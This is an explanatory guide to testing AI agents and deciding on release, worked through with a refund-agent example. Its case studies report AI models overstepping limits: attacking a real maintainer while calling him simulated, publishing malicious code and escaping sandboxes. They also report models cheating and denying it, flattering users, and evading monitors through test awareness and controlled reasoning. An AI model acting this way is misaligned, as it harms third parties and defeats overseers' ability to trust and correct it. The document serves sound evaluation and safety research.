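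*Screen Before You Serve* acknowledges that Nubank's simulation doesn't test delays, stored data or side effects, because it replaces any tool that changes something with a stand-in that returns invented replies. The refund agent could run a million conversations in such a simulation without making a double payment, because no payment would arrive late.

A company launching its first agent also has no earlier agent's conversations to replay, but it could start from messages that customers wrote to its employees. Williams and colleagues tried something similar with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so even fairly old conversations are useful. They showed this for ordinary chat but not for agents.

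### What no formula repairs

Every estimate in this section assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the agent pays twice in 2% of the tasks where the payment service is slow. In the spring, when the company collects its sample, the service is slow in 0.5% of tasks, so the failure rate is one in 10,000. During the November sales, the service is slow in 5% of tasks, so the rate rises to one in 1,000 even though nobody has changed the agent. More tests based on the spring sample would only give a more precise estimate of the spring rate.

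In OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, though updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. They now think the most recent conversations may predict future rates better than a longer history.

The refund company can estimate the failure rate separately for slow and normal payments, then recalculate the total when the mix changes. But it can do this only for conditions it has thought to record. Dishonest customers are even harder to account for. A message that tricks the agent may be one in ten million messages from ordinary customers, but once a fraudster discovers it and posts it online, hundreds of people may send it in a day.

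Failures can happen in clusters. If double payments were independent, a rate of one in 10,000 would usually mean between 80 and 120 a month. If they all come from outages, the company might have none for two months and then 300 in one afternoon, which is much harder for its staff to deal with. Clustering may also make its tests less informative than they seem. Suppose it runs 3,000 tasks over 30 simulated days, and whether the agent fails depends on what kind of day it is. It then has only 30 independent tests, and by the rule of three, up to 10% of days could still be bad. Similarly, if it runs 600 tasks five times each and the failure depends mainly on the task, it has closer to 600 independent tests than 3,000.

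The same problem limits how much safety a second check can add. If the agent makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 tasks and a second agent misses one mistake in 1,000, we can expect one undetected mistake in a million tasks only if the second agent is no more likely to miss the first agent's mistakes than any others. Butler and Finelli objected to assuming such independence for aircraft computers that run separately written programs and compare the results, because engineers can't confirm it by experiment at the very low failure rates that matter. Two agents built on the same model are especially likely to share mistakes.

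An estimate also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. If the agent fails in test 2,000 and the engineers rewrite its instructions, the 1,999 clean tests before that were of a different agent. The count has to start again with new tasks, since the engineers may have fixed only the case they saw. It also has to start again when the supplier changes the model. A company that switched from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 without changing its own instructions or tools would still have had a model that misreported its tools three times as often. The refund company can ask its supplier to keep the tested version available for a fixed period, and set aside time and money for another 30,000 runs before it moves to the next version.

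## Judging the results when the system may know it is being tested

At five minutes each, the transcripts of the refund company's 30,000 runs would take a person 2,500 hours to read, so the company has to rely on a grader to find most of the failures, and graders make mistakes. The agent may also have behaved unusually well or badly because it suspected it was being tested, in which case even a perfect grader would report a misleading failure rate.

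### Programs, people and models as graders

A program that compares the payments ledger before and after a run gives the same result every time and hardly ever miscounts payments. When it goes wrong, somebody has usually defined the failure badly or left a record out of the comparison. The program can't judge whether a message misled a customer. Human reviewers can, and they also notice failures nobody defined, but they are slow and get tired. Language models are fast enough to read everything, but it is harder to know how far to trust them.

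The best judge model in the Bloom study ranked transcripts much as people did, but a judge can rank transcripts exactly as people do and still make a serious error in its scores. If a judge scores every transcript three points higher than people do, the order stays the same, but a company that counts a score of 7 as a failure will also count transcripts that people would score 4.

A model acting as judge might also favour its own work. Anthropic used to avoid this by using a version of its previous leading model as the judge. For Claude Mythos Preview, it used both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the results, reports no sign of self-favouring, because the scores followed the same trends with either judge. This is evidence against favouritism towards one model, but two judges from the same developer could share a bias.

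An agent's explanations can also mislead a grader. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own security incidents, the ones that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. The refund company's grader should likewise check the ledger before it reads the agent's account.

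### 209 flags and nine failures

Suppose the agent fails in 10 of 10,000 runs, and the grader catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 2% of the good runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Good runs | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| All runs | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

Only about 4% of the flagged runs are real failures, because good runs outnumber failures by almost a thousand to one. If the company reported the share of flagged runs as its failure rate, it would report 2.1%, or 20,900 failures a month, when the true number is 1,000.

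So a person has to read the flagged runs. Reading 209 runs at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, which is manageable. But the reviewer will dismiss more than 20 false alarms for every failure, and may start dismissing everything. The company can slip in a few runs that it knows failed, like the canaries Mitchell and colleagues proposed for human overseers.

If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the company finds nine failures and reports 0.09%, which is slightly too low. Reading 500 of the unflagged runs at random gives only a 5% chance of finding the tenth. The company can more easily measure how much the grader misses by giving it 100 known double payments and counting how many it flags, then correct its estimates. If the grader catches only half the failures, the upper bound after 30,000 runs without a confirmed failure is 0.02%, not 0.01%.

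Subtracting the 200 false flags that the company expects is not a reliable substitute for the review. Even if the 2% is exactly right, chance alone can easily move the number of false flags by 28 in either direction, and there are only nine real ones to find. A second grader would help more. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, both would flag about eight real failures and four false ones. The improvement would be smaller if both graders were built on the same model.

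Comparisons are more robust than single rates. If a new version of the agent gets 300 flags on the same tasks instead of 209, the false flags largely cancel out, and the company can estimate that the new version has about 100 more failures. Anthropic says it has the most confidence in such comparisons because it could not check every classification by hand. The false flags don't cancel out if the new version's writing style also makes the grader more or less likely to flag it.

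### Two suspicions with opposite effects

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI distinguish between a model suspecting that its surroundings are simulated and suspecting that somebody is checking how well it behaves. A single score for test awareness can mix the two. A refund agent that thinks the payments are fake might be careless with them, and the test would overstate its failure rate. If the agent instead thinks its employer is checking whether it respects the approval limit, it might be unusually careful, and the test would understate that rate.

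A model may recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise, so researchers have to measure recognition and its effect on behaviour separately.

### Measuring recognition

The simplest way to check whether a model can tell it is being tested is to ask it. In their simulated AI lab, Souly and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned being tested less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, yet both could tell tests from real use when asked. A model that never mentions being tested may therefore still be able to recognize a test.

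A model's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Anthropic found that Claude often answered "What's going on?" differently from a direct question about whether it was connected to the real internet. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. A model may also deny what it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it.

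Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes while it works. In UK AISI's simulations of cyber exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the other models in fewer than 10%. But models don't write down everything that affects their actions, and some can control what they write. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks the model among the company's most capable at controlling its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening.

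Counting remarks about tests can also mislead. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more frequent and differently worded refusals, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

The third approach is to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic uses one tool that turns this activity into a paragraph of ordinary language, and another that measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word. The paragraphs can contain made-up details and the second tool gives only single words, so Anthropic gives more weight to results when the two tools agree. It still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

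Using methods of this kind, Anthropic estimated that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the system card quoted in jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), gives a figure of 43% for the latest model, Mythos 5.2. The same measure gave 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

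The newer measure is stricter, so 29% and 43% can't be read as one trend. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and only scores of 6 or more count. Those scores require signs that the tested model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

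### Measuring the effect on behaviour

A score of 6 or more suggests that recognition mattered in that run, but it doesn't show whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is cheema's main criticism of the Mythos 5.2 system card, and it is fair. A judge that looks at a single run has to guess what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test. To show an effect, testers need a second run in which the suspicion is weaker and everything else is the same.

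Researchers can try to produce that second run by changing the model's internal activity. They find the pattern that accompanies recognition of a test, suppress it, and repeat the scenario. If harmful actions become more common, the model's suspicion that it was being tested had probably been reducing them. Anthropic has used this approach on Mythos Preview. Suppressing one pattern may disturb others, so a careful experimenter also suppresses unrelated patterns to see whether the behaviour changes just as much.

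The other way is to change the evidence the model sees. Anthropic did this with an incident of its own, a run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. It restarted the run just before the model committed to that plan, and added signs that the internet the model had reached was real. The share of restarts in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%.

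Only an unmistakable statement changed the model's behavior. When Anthropic added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The refund company can't examine its rented model's internal activity, but it can change the cues that suggest a test. It could run each of 1,000 returns twice, once in a shop called "Test Store 3" with customers named Customer 1 and Customer 2, and once in a plausible shop whose customers have ordinary names. If the agent splits refunds more often in one version, its behaviour depends on how the environment looks. If the results match, the company has learned less, because the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

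### Two investigations of Mythos 5

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software maintainer during AISI's test in July. The model had called him a "persona" and treated him as part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary of its work so far. They took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with another model simulating every tool reply, or stopped it and asked it about the situation.

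With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm someone. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. The model might obey more reliably in practice, where such an instruction would normally come from the user rather than a summary.

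Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Still, the result is a strong warning against testing a system by asking it questions. If the refund agent says it must never split a refund to avoid the approval limit, the company has learned very little about what the agent will do when a customer wants a refund for a washing machine on a Saturday evening.

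Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. It cited a file in his project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. It also treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the actual year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. All of the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the model carry on.

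The researchers call this motivated reasoning. Lack of ability doesn't explain it well, since less capable Claude models made fewer such mistakes. The researchers suspect training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish its tasks, but they had no access to the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

Anthropic had reached a similar view of its own incident in September. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool reply from that run individually, and they judged 79% of the replies to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. It could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but the work it had already done led it to interpret them differently.

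Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped the limits of AISI's test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic rated the main case about as serious as its own, but thought the model had strayed slightly less from its task because it had tried permitted methods first. XenoSpectrum also reports that the model was less likely to attack when it recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once it had begun.

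That fits an experiment from Anthropic's September assessment. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the harmful step, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder. A tester who puts the approval limit in the refund agent's instructions and then runs a two-step task may therefore see better behavior than the agent would show after an hour of work.

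### Why the newer models did better

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber exercises, two to five times each, to see how common this behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
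|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

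GPT-5.5 scored zero mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might attempt it. The zero for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it ran out of space for its reasoning.

Anthropic and AISI agree that Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it, but they disagree about why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

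AISI bases its case on how much more often the newer Claude models suspected that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% when asked afterwards. The newer models did both much more often. In the replications of the July incident, Opus 5.5 never attacked, and the researchers who read its runs thought this might be partly because it suspected a test.

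An experiment on training offers some evidence for Anthropic's explanation. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of that training. This is better evidence about cause than a comparison of finished models, which differ in many ways. But the experiment measured biased reasoning, not attacks, and a model could recognise that test too.

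Both explanations could be partly right. To tell which matters more, someone would have to rerun AISI's exercises on the newer models while suppressing their recognition that they are being tested. If the models still hardly ever attacked, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger.

The failure rates also depend on the exercise. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's set, but they took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs on Anthropic's faulty exercise. Although the two tests count different actions, Mythos 5 failed much more often than its successors on both, so the ranking seems more dependable than any of the percentages.

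### When a model says that nothing is real

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence, even though the models often said that they were in a simulation, and in AISI's experiments they were. In July, Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated. OpenAI has also found statements of this kind in 0.76% of its staff's real work with a model. If a model acts badly whenever it takes a situation to be simulated, and is sometimes wrong, it can harm real people.

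The advice is sound but limited. Bad behaviour in a simulation shows that a model is capable of it under some belief that might also arise in real use, but not how often it will happen. GPT-6 Astra correctly recognised the simulation in most of its runs, so its 32% rate could be far from its rate on a real network. AISI replies that the model's attacks broke the limits of the exercise whether or not it believed the network was real.

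The refund company can apply the same rule and count a run as a failure if the agent pays a customer twice, even if it first wrote that the shop looks like a demonstration. The company should also record such remarks and report separate failure rates for runs with and without them. A run in which the agent behaves well but remarks that somebody is probably checking it should count for less than an ordinary pass. It should still be included, because the runs in which the agent suspects a test may also be the ones with the strongest temptations.

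### What the remedies leave uncertain

Testers can make the test harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", which measures how easily Petri's transcripts can be distinguished from real use, and a study of what happens when the auditor gets resources from real deployments. Testers can try to improve the win rate, but even with a good score, the model under test may notice something that whoever compared the transcripts missed.

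Some situations also look suspicious however realistic the rest of the test is, because they hardly ever happen in real life. An administrator's password in the notes on a shop order looks like bait, while an angry customer with a broken kettle is easy to make ordinary.

Testers can avoid inventing a situation by replaying real tasks. According to jc-aiwiki, Anthropic spent 24 hours on quick checks, including a replay of a week of real prompts from its internal coding agents, before it let its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent. The tool replies may still be invented, as in OpenAI's simulation of deployment, and a week of ordinary work contains few strong temptations to misbehave. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the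 company. Long tasks on a live network were hard to test in 24 hours.

Comparing test results with behaviour after release is the most direct check, although it comes too late to prevent the first failures. Suppose the refund agent split four of 1,000 refunds in testing and 20 of the first 1,000 large refunds in real use. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The agent may have behaved better in testing because it recognised the test, but it's also possible that real customers were more insistent or the approval queue was slower.

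The company can narrow this down by rebuilding the 20 real cases in its test environment and running each one several times. If the agent splits those refunds there too, the original tests lacked the right cases, and adding them will help. If it leaves them for the manager every time, something about the environment is changing its behaviour. The agent may be responding to signs that the shop isn't real, or just to a manager who always answers within a minute.

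## Deciding on release and learning from what follows

In the refund company's tests, the agent made no double payments in 30,000 ordinary tasks, but it split the refund in four of 1,000 returns above the approval limit. The sales team wants to launch on Monday. The company should judge whether these results are good enough by the standard it set before seeing them.

### Thresholds and the person who can refuse

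There is no standard release threshold, and Huo and colleagues found that teams set their own for each project. The refund company can base its threshold on the harm it is willing to accept. If the shops can tolerate 100 double payments a month, or about 4,000 euros at 40 euros each, the agent can fail in at most one task in 10,000. This limit should apply to the upper bound on the failure rate. Applying it to the observed rate would make it easier to pass by testing less, since 100 runs without a failure give an observed rate of zero but can't rule out a true rate of 3%.

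The agent narrowly passes on double payments. Suppose the company had set a limit on split refunds of one in 1,000 large returns. The agent split four refunds, so it fails on this measure.

The company should also decide in advance how many batches of tests to run. An agent that makes a duplicate payment in one of every 10,000 tasks has a 5% chance of getting through a batch of 30,000 tests without a failure. If the company runs ten such batches and counts only the best one, the chance that it shows no failures rises to 40%. An engineer may honestly blame a failed batch on a fault in the test environment and run it again, and people look harder for such faults when a launch is close. So the company should write down beforehand what makes a batch invalid, and report every batch.

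One named person should have to sign the release, and should be free to refuse. The head of sales is a poor choice. The head of payments would be better, provided her bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. If the chief executive can overrule her, he should have to put his reasons in writing. The company could also ask an engineer from one of the online shops, which bear the cost of double payments, to review the tests.

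### Four possible decisions

The person who signs doesn't have to choose between a full launch and none.

| Decision | When it fits | What it could mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The agent met every threshold in realistic tests | The agent handles all refunds, and people approve those above 500 euros |
| Narrower permissions | The failures come from work that the company can take away from the agent | Employees handle every return above 500 euros |
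| Staged release | The agent met the thresholds, but the tests left out something that only real use contains | The agent serves 1% of customers, then 10%, then all |
| Delay | A serious failure could happen anywhere, or nobody understands its cause | Engineers find out why the agent merged two customers' accounts |

Because of the split refunds, the agent should have narrower permissions. Large returns make up only 1% of the work, so the agent could still handle the other 99%. But handling 10,000 large returns a month, at five minutes each, would take about five full-time employees. That cost may tempt the company to give the work back to the agent before anyone has fixed the problem.

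A staged release limits the damage from surprises, but its small early stages reveal little about rare failures. If the first stage covers 1% of customers, an agent that makes a double payment once in 10,000 tasks has a 37% chance of getting through the first month without one. The company would learn much more about common problems, such as real customers being more persistent than simulated ones. It should decide before the first stage what result would stop it from moving to the next.

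### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case covers one stated use or, as Britain's AI Security Institute put it in 2024, "a particular training or deployment context". The writer states a claim, gives the evidence for it, lists what has to be true for the evidence to count, and says what would defeat the claim. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | What would defeat it |
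|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes at most 100 double payments a month | 30,000 tasks without one, and a grader that caught all 100 planted double payments | Outages stay as common as in the sample, and the real payment provider treats repeated requests as the copy does | Clearly more than 100 in a month, or a new rule at the provider |
| No order receives more than 500 euros without approval | A proof that the payment tool's running total works, plus tests with simultaneous requests | Every refund goes through the tool | A refund paid as store credit or booked under another order |
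| The agent cannot delete customer records | Someone tried to delete a practice record with every credential the agent can reach | No other credential is within reach | An administrator's password in an order note |
| The agent behaves in real use as it did in the tests | It behaved the same in an obvious test shop and a realistic one | It did not take both for tests | More failures in real use than chance would explain |

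The last claim has the weakest support, and the first depends on it. Without a safety case, a manager might see 30,000 clean runs and never ask about test awareness. The company can also use the table to decide what to watch after release. If the provider changes how it handles repeated requests, the company can immediately see that the double-payment claim has lost part of its support.

But a team that wants to launch can usually write a persuasive argument for launching, so the company should ask someone else to look for flaws in it and let that person add to the last column.

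### How the largest developers decide

The companies that build the most powerful models began publishing safety policies in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. A capability threshold, unlike the refund company's limit on failures, concerns what a model could do or help someone do, such as build a biological weapon. A model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards.

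OpenAI has two such levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, names Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

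Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group first reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. The group can advise against a release, but the company's leaders, who are also responsible for its revenue, make the decision.

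In November 2026, OpenAI described a process in which a model moves from research to use by employees and then to public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. Before employees get the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests, examines the alerts from employees' use, and has outsiders test its most capable models. Employees' use is therefore an early stage of release in which the model already has access to the internet and the company's own systems.

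OpenAI also wants structured safety documents before it continues any major run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that standard an "aspirational north star". The paper explains that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

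A safety case for training can be useful even though no customer is using the model yet. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Recent incidents support this. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. A review just before public release would have come too late. The institute wants to develop good practice with the industry and is not asking for binding requirements.

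OpenAI has also invited four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These reviewers get much better access than outsiders usually do, but OpenAI could withdraw the invitation. The British institute also relies on voluntary access, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

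These processes sometimes stop a release. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed the limits of its task.

### Fixed and flexible thresholds

Microsoft's policy describes its thresholds in words instead of numbers. Microsoft argues that understanding of these risks is still at an early stage and that developers need flexibility across different models and contexts. Rules can also go out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because it considers them outdated. Amodei similarly complains that fixed lists of requirements absorb effort while missing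 big risks.

Being flexible about a threshold can also mean making it stricter. If the refund company finds during testing that the shops' fraud software blocks customers who receive two refunds, the company should no longer accept 100 double payments a month.

A company may relax a threshold when its product falls short, and all twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for their own revision. Outsiders may also struggle to judge a decision made against a flexible standard. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, but that phrase doesn't specify what the bar was. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide.

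OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). It therefore proposes thresholds that all developers would share, though it leaves open where the first one should lie and how a developer would pass it. It has also asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements. The argument is sound, because no developer can gain customers by ignoring a threshold that every developer has to meet, though a company that is ahead may also have selfish reasons to want such rules.

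A company can keep most of the benefits of flexibility if it lets itself tighten a threshold at any time but loosen one only for the version after the one under test. It should also keep the old threshold on record next to the new one. This wouldn't stop a determined chief executive, but it would make the change visible to the shops and the board.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday, OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each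 week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing didn't stop the update. Standard test sets measured maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, mainly to track progress. No test in the release process specifically measured flattery.

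Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared results such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and these users seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of the good numbers, despite the experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

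The trial with users was a small staged release, and it failed because nobody was measuring the harm. The trial measured approval, which is a poor way to detect flattery because people often enjoy being flattered. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. A model trained to win approval will probably look better in a trial that measures approval, even if it wins that approval through flattery.

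OpenAI's early view was that several changes to the model, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. The refund agent has the same weakness if it can handle a foreign currency and an outage separately but not together.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgment. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* calls OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin" and notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions before the update, so restoring the old version didn't solve the whole problem.

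The promise seems to have had some effect. OpenAI gave a poor score for deception as one of its reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, while such a score would probably not have stopped a launch in April 2025.

### Waymo's cars and the construction closure

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction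 zones despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets.

That month, Fortune reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that the company's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Both the record and the ban can be justified, because we can learn very little about a rare situation from an average. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 passes through a construction closure, and that Waymo's cars cause injury crashes there at 1,000 times the average human rate. Those miles would add crashes equal to 1,000/100,000, or 1%, of the human total. The overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%. The figure also leaves out dangerous events that injure nobody, such as a car driving into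 a closure while the workers are on their break.

The average may also be of little use for judging freeway driving. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas. To judge how the cars handle closures, the DMV would need to know how often they encountered one and how often they drove into it.

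The strongest argument against the ban is that passengers may switch to human drivers, who may crash more often. If Waymo's advantage on freeways is as large as it is overall, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. But nobody can work that out from the overall figure. The people most at risk in a closure are also road workers, who did not choose to ride in a driverless car.

Waymo expands into new areas through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. This may well have contributed to its low crash rate, but it did not stop the cars from entering closures. The problem emerged in real use, partly through another driver's video of the traffic stop. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* points out that Waymo had also halted freeway rides in California earlier in the year. The company therefore knew that its cars had problems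 there. Its corrections then failed. Closures differ in their cones, signs and lighting, so a correction that works for one may not work for the next.

The DMV could act within six days because it had issued the permits. It didn't have to wait for an injury, and it could narrow Waymo's permissions while leaving the rest of its service running. Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026) reports that the restriction will stay until Waymo proves it has fixed the problems. That may be slow because, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the DMV also restricted the permit for driverless testing, so Waymo can't gather the proof by sending empty cars onto California's freeways.

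### Testing again after a failure or a change

When the refund agent fails after release, the company should turn the failure into a permanent test. Suppose the agent pays a customer twice because the shop cancelled her order while the refund was in progress. Engineers first recreate the case in the test environment and confirm that the agent fails there too. They then write variations with different currencies, delays and wording, and a colleague hides some of these from whoever is fixing the problem. If the agent then passes the original case but fails the hidden ones, the engineers haven't fixed the underlying cause.

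One clean run doesn't show that a fix worked. If the agent used to fail the case in one run out of five, it needs 14 clean runs before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, because an unfixed agent would pass all 14 only about 4% of the time (0.8^14). Showing that it now fails in less than 1% of runs takes about 300 clean runs. OpenAI tests its monitoring in a similar way, by replaying situations in which a model misbehaved to see whether new safeguards catch the misbehavior.

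The company should keep these old failures separate from the random sample it uses to estimate the failure rate. If it adds 500 difficult cases to the sample, the measured rate will rise even though the agent is no worse. Underestimating the rate is more dangerous. After engineers have fixed all 500 failures, the agent will pass every one, and a manager may take this as proof that it hardly ever fails.

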